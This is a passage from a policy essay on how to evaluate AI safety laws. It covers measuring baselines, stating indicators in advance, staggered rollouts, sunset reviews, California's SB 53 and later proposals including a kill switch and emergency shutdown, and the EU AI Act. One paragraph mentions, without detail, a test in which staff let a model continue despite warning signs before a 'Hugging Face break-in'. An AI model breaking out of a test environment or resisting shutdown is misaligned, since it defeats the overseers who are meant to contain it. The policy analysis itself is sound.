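Whether governments drop failed rules depends partly on the kind of rule. President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, about fifteen months after Biden signed it. A statute is harder to remove because a legislature has to vote again. In California, officials recommended much stronger powers less than fourteen months after Newsom signed SB 53. Supporters of regulation can say the officials were learning from new incidents, while opponents can say that rules only ever get stricter. One way to tell which is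 happening is to ask supporters in advance what evidence would lead them to relax the rule.

Waiting may also lead to permanent harm, because a government can repeal a bad rule, even if slowly, but can't undo a catastrophe. Gibson and Tang conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution because the harm could be so severe. Their argument is strongest for cheap rules that a legislature can easily reverse. It is much weaker for a rule that could delay medical treatments for years, since the deaths of people waiting for those treatments couldn't be undone either.

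### Making a rule easier to judge

Evaluators struggle with many existing rules because nobody collected the right information when the rules began. Legislators can fix much of this cheaply.

Policymakers can start by measuring a baseline before a rule takes effect. Illinois's audit duty begins in January 2028, so the state could use 2027 to have independent teams test a random sample of developers' safeguards and record how many serious flaws they find. An earlier baseline is better because developers may already be improving in anticipation of the audits. Without a baseline, an evaluator would have to reconstruct the past from whatever records companies had kept.

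Legislators should also choose the indicators and state the results they expect before the rule takes effect. They might predict, for example, that the share of serious flaws developers fix within 90 days will rise from 50% to 80% in two years. Opponents could add their own prediction, such as a three-month delay to new models. Writing both predictions down would make it harder for either side to explain away a bad result. Legislators who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive could also agree on what each finding should lead to, such as wider audits if serious flaws are common and fewer audits if they are rare.

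Staggered start dates create a temporary comparison group. If a lottery put five developers under a rule in January and five more a year later, evaluators could compare the two groups for a year, and every developer would end up with the same duties. With so few developers, evaluators could detect only a very large effect, as with the randomised enforcement described earlier. Regulators could instead stagger the duties, so that half the developers start with audits of their cybersecurity and half with audits of their safeguards against biological weapons, and each half adds the other kind a year later. Each developer's unaudited area would serve as a comparison for its audited one, although audits of one area might make staff more careful in both.

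Researchers need access to the results, which a government can provide without publishing security secrets. It could let approved researchers work with confidential reports on a secure system and publish their findings after removing sensitive details. It should choose researchers with different views on AI rules, because a group picked only by the regulator might judge the regulator's work too kindly.

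The last device is a date by which the legislature must review the rule or let it expire. Expiry makes repeal the default, which addresses the worry that governments never drop failed rules. But legislators might take five years without a catastrophe as proof that the rule is unnecessary, when those years would be almost no evidence about a rule meant to prevent one. A review would be more useful if the law required it to use the baseline and indicators chosen at the start.

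### What existing laws provide

California's SB 53 has some of these features. Besides the yearly incident summaries that start in January 2027, the attorney general must produce a similar summary of whistleblowers' reports, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill just before it passed. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months by default. These risk summaries are confidential, but officials could use them to follow the same company over time.

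Another useful provision lets developers black out trade secrets and security details in the documents they publish, but requires them to keep the full versions for five years. If a legislature later gave researchers access to the full versions before that period ended, the researchers could still recover evidence from the law's first years.

The California Department of Technology must also review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes to which models and developers it covers. That should help the law keep up with the technology. *The California Report* had advised governments to be ready both to adjust the threshold and to replace a measure such as computing power altogether. But this review does not assess whether the law works, and none of these duties requires anyone to estimate what developers would have done without it.

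The EU's AI Act has a broader review clause, which, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to report on the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission must also consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. The first full report would come three years after the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Three years is long enough to study compliance and costs, but several generations of models will have been replaced by then, so evaluators would do well to start collecting data now.

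#### California's next laws

California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed in September, asked officials to assess the "potential efficacy" of several changes to the law, including placing independent auditors inside developers' offices and requiring a kill switch that outsiders would test regularly. It also told officials to finish the criteria for SB 813's expert auditors by May 2027, eight months before that law's deadline.

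The resulting proposals came out on November 18. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they include state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting and a power to limit AI that designs its own successors. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state could also order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong.

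Incident reporting and independent testing are process rules, in Casper and colleagues' terms, so uncertainty about the danger is a reason to adopt them. A limit on AI that designs its successors is a substantive rule, and the state should have better evidence before imposing one. The shutdown power is more like an option, since it imposes little burden until somebody uses it, although the threat of a mistaken shutdown could still discourage investment.

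Regular tests would make the kill switch unusually easy to evaluate. Inspectors could run unannounced drills and record how long each shutdown took. By the rule of three, thirty consecutive successes would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 10%, but that is far more than anyone could learn by waiting for emergencies. The drills would not show whether managers would press the switch in a real emergency. OpenAI's staff, for example, saw warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in and let the test continue.

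Newsom said on December 1 that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the proposals, and that he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare before the bills passed (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). Moses explains that laws passed in an ordinary session usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to speed them up. Newsom would like a special session, which would let the laws take effect immediately, but the decision will probably fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to act fast on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers.

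Speed makes sense if the danger is growing, but a law that takes effect at once leaves no time to measure what developers were doing before it. The preparatory order could solve this problem if agencies getting ready to enforce the bills used the same weeks to ask each large developer how many incidents it had in 2026, how quickly it can shut down a model and which outside tests it already pays for. The answers would be incomplete, and some developers might refuse to respond, but evaluators would have a baseline, which they lacked for SB 53.
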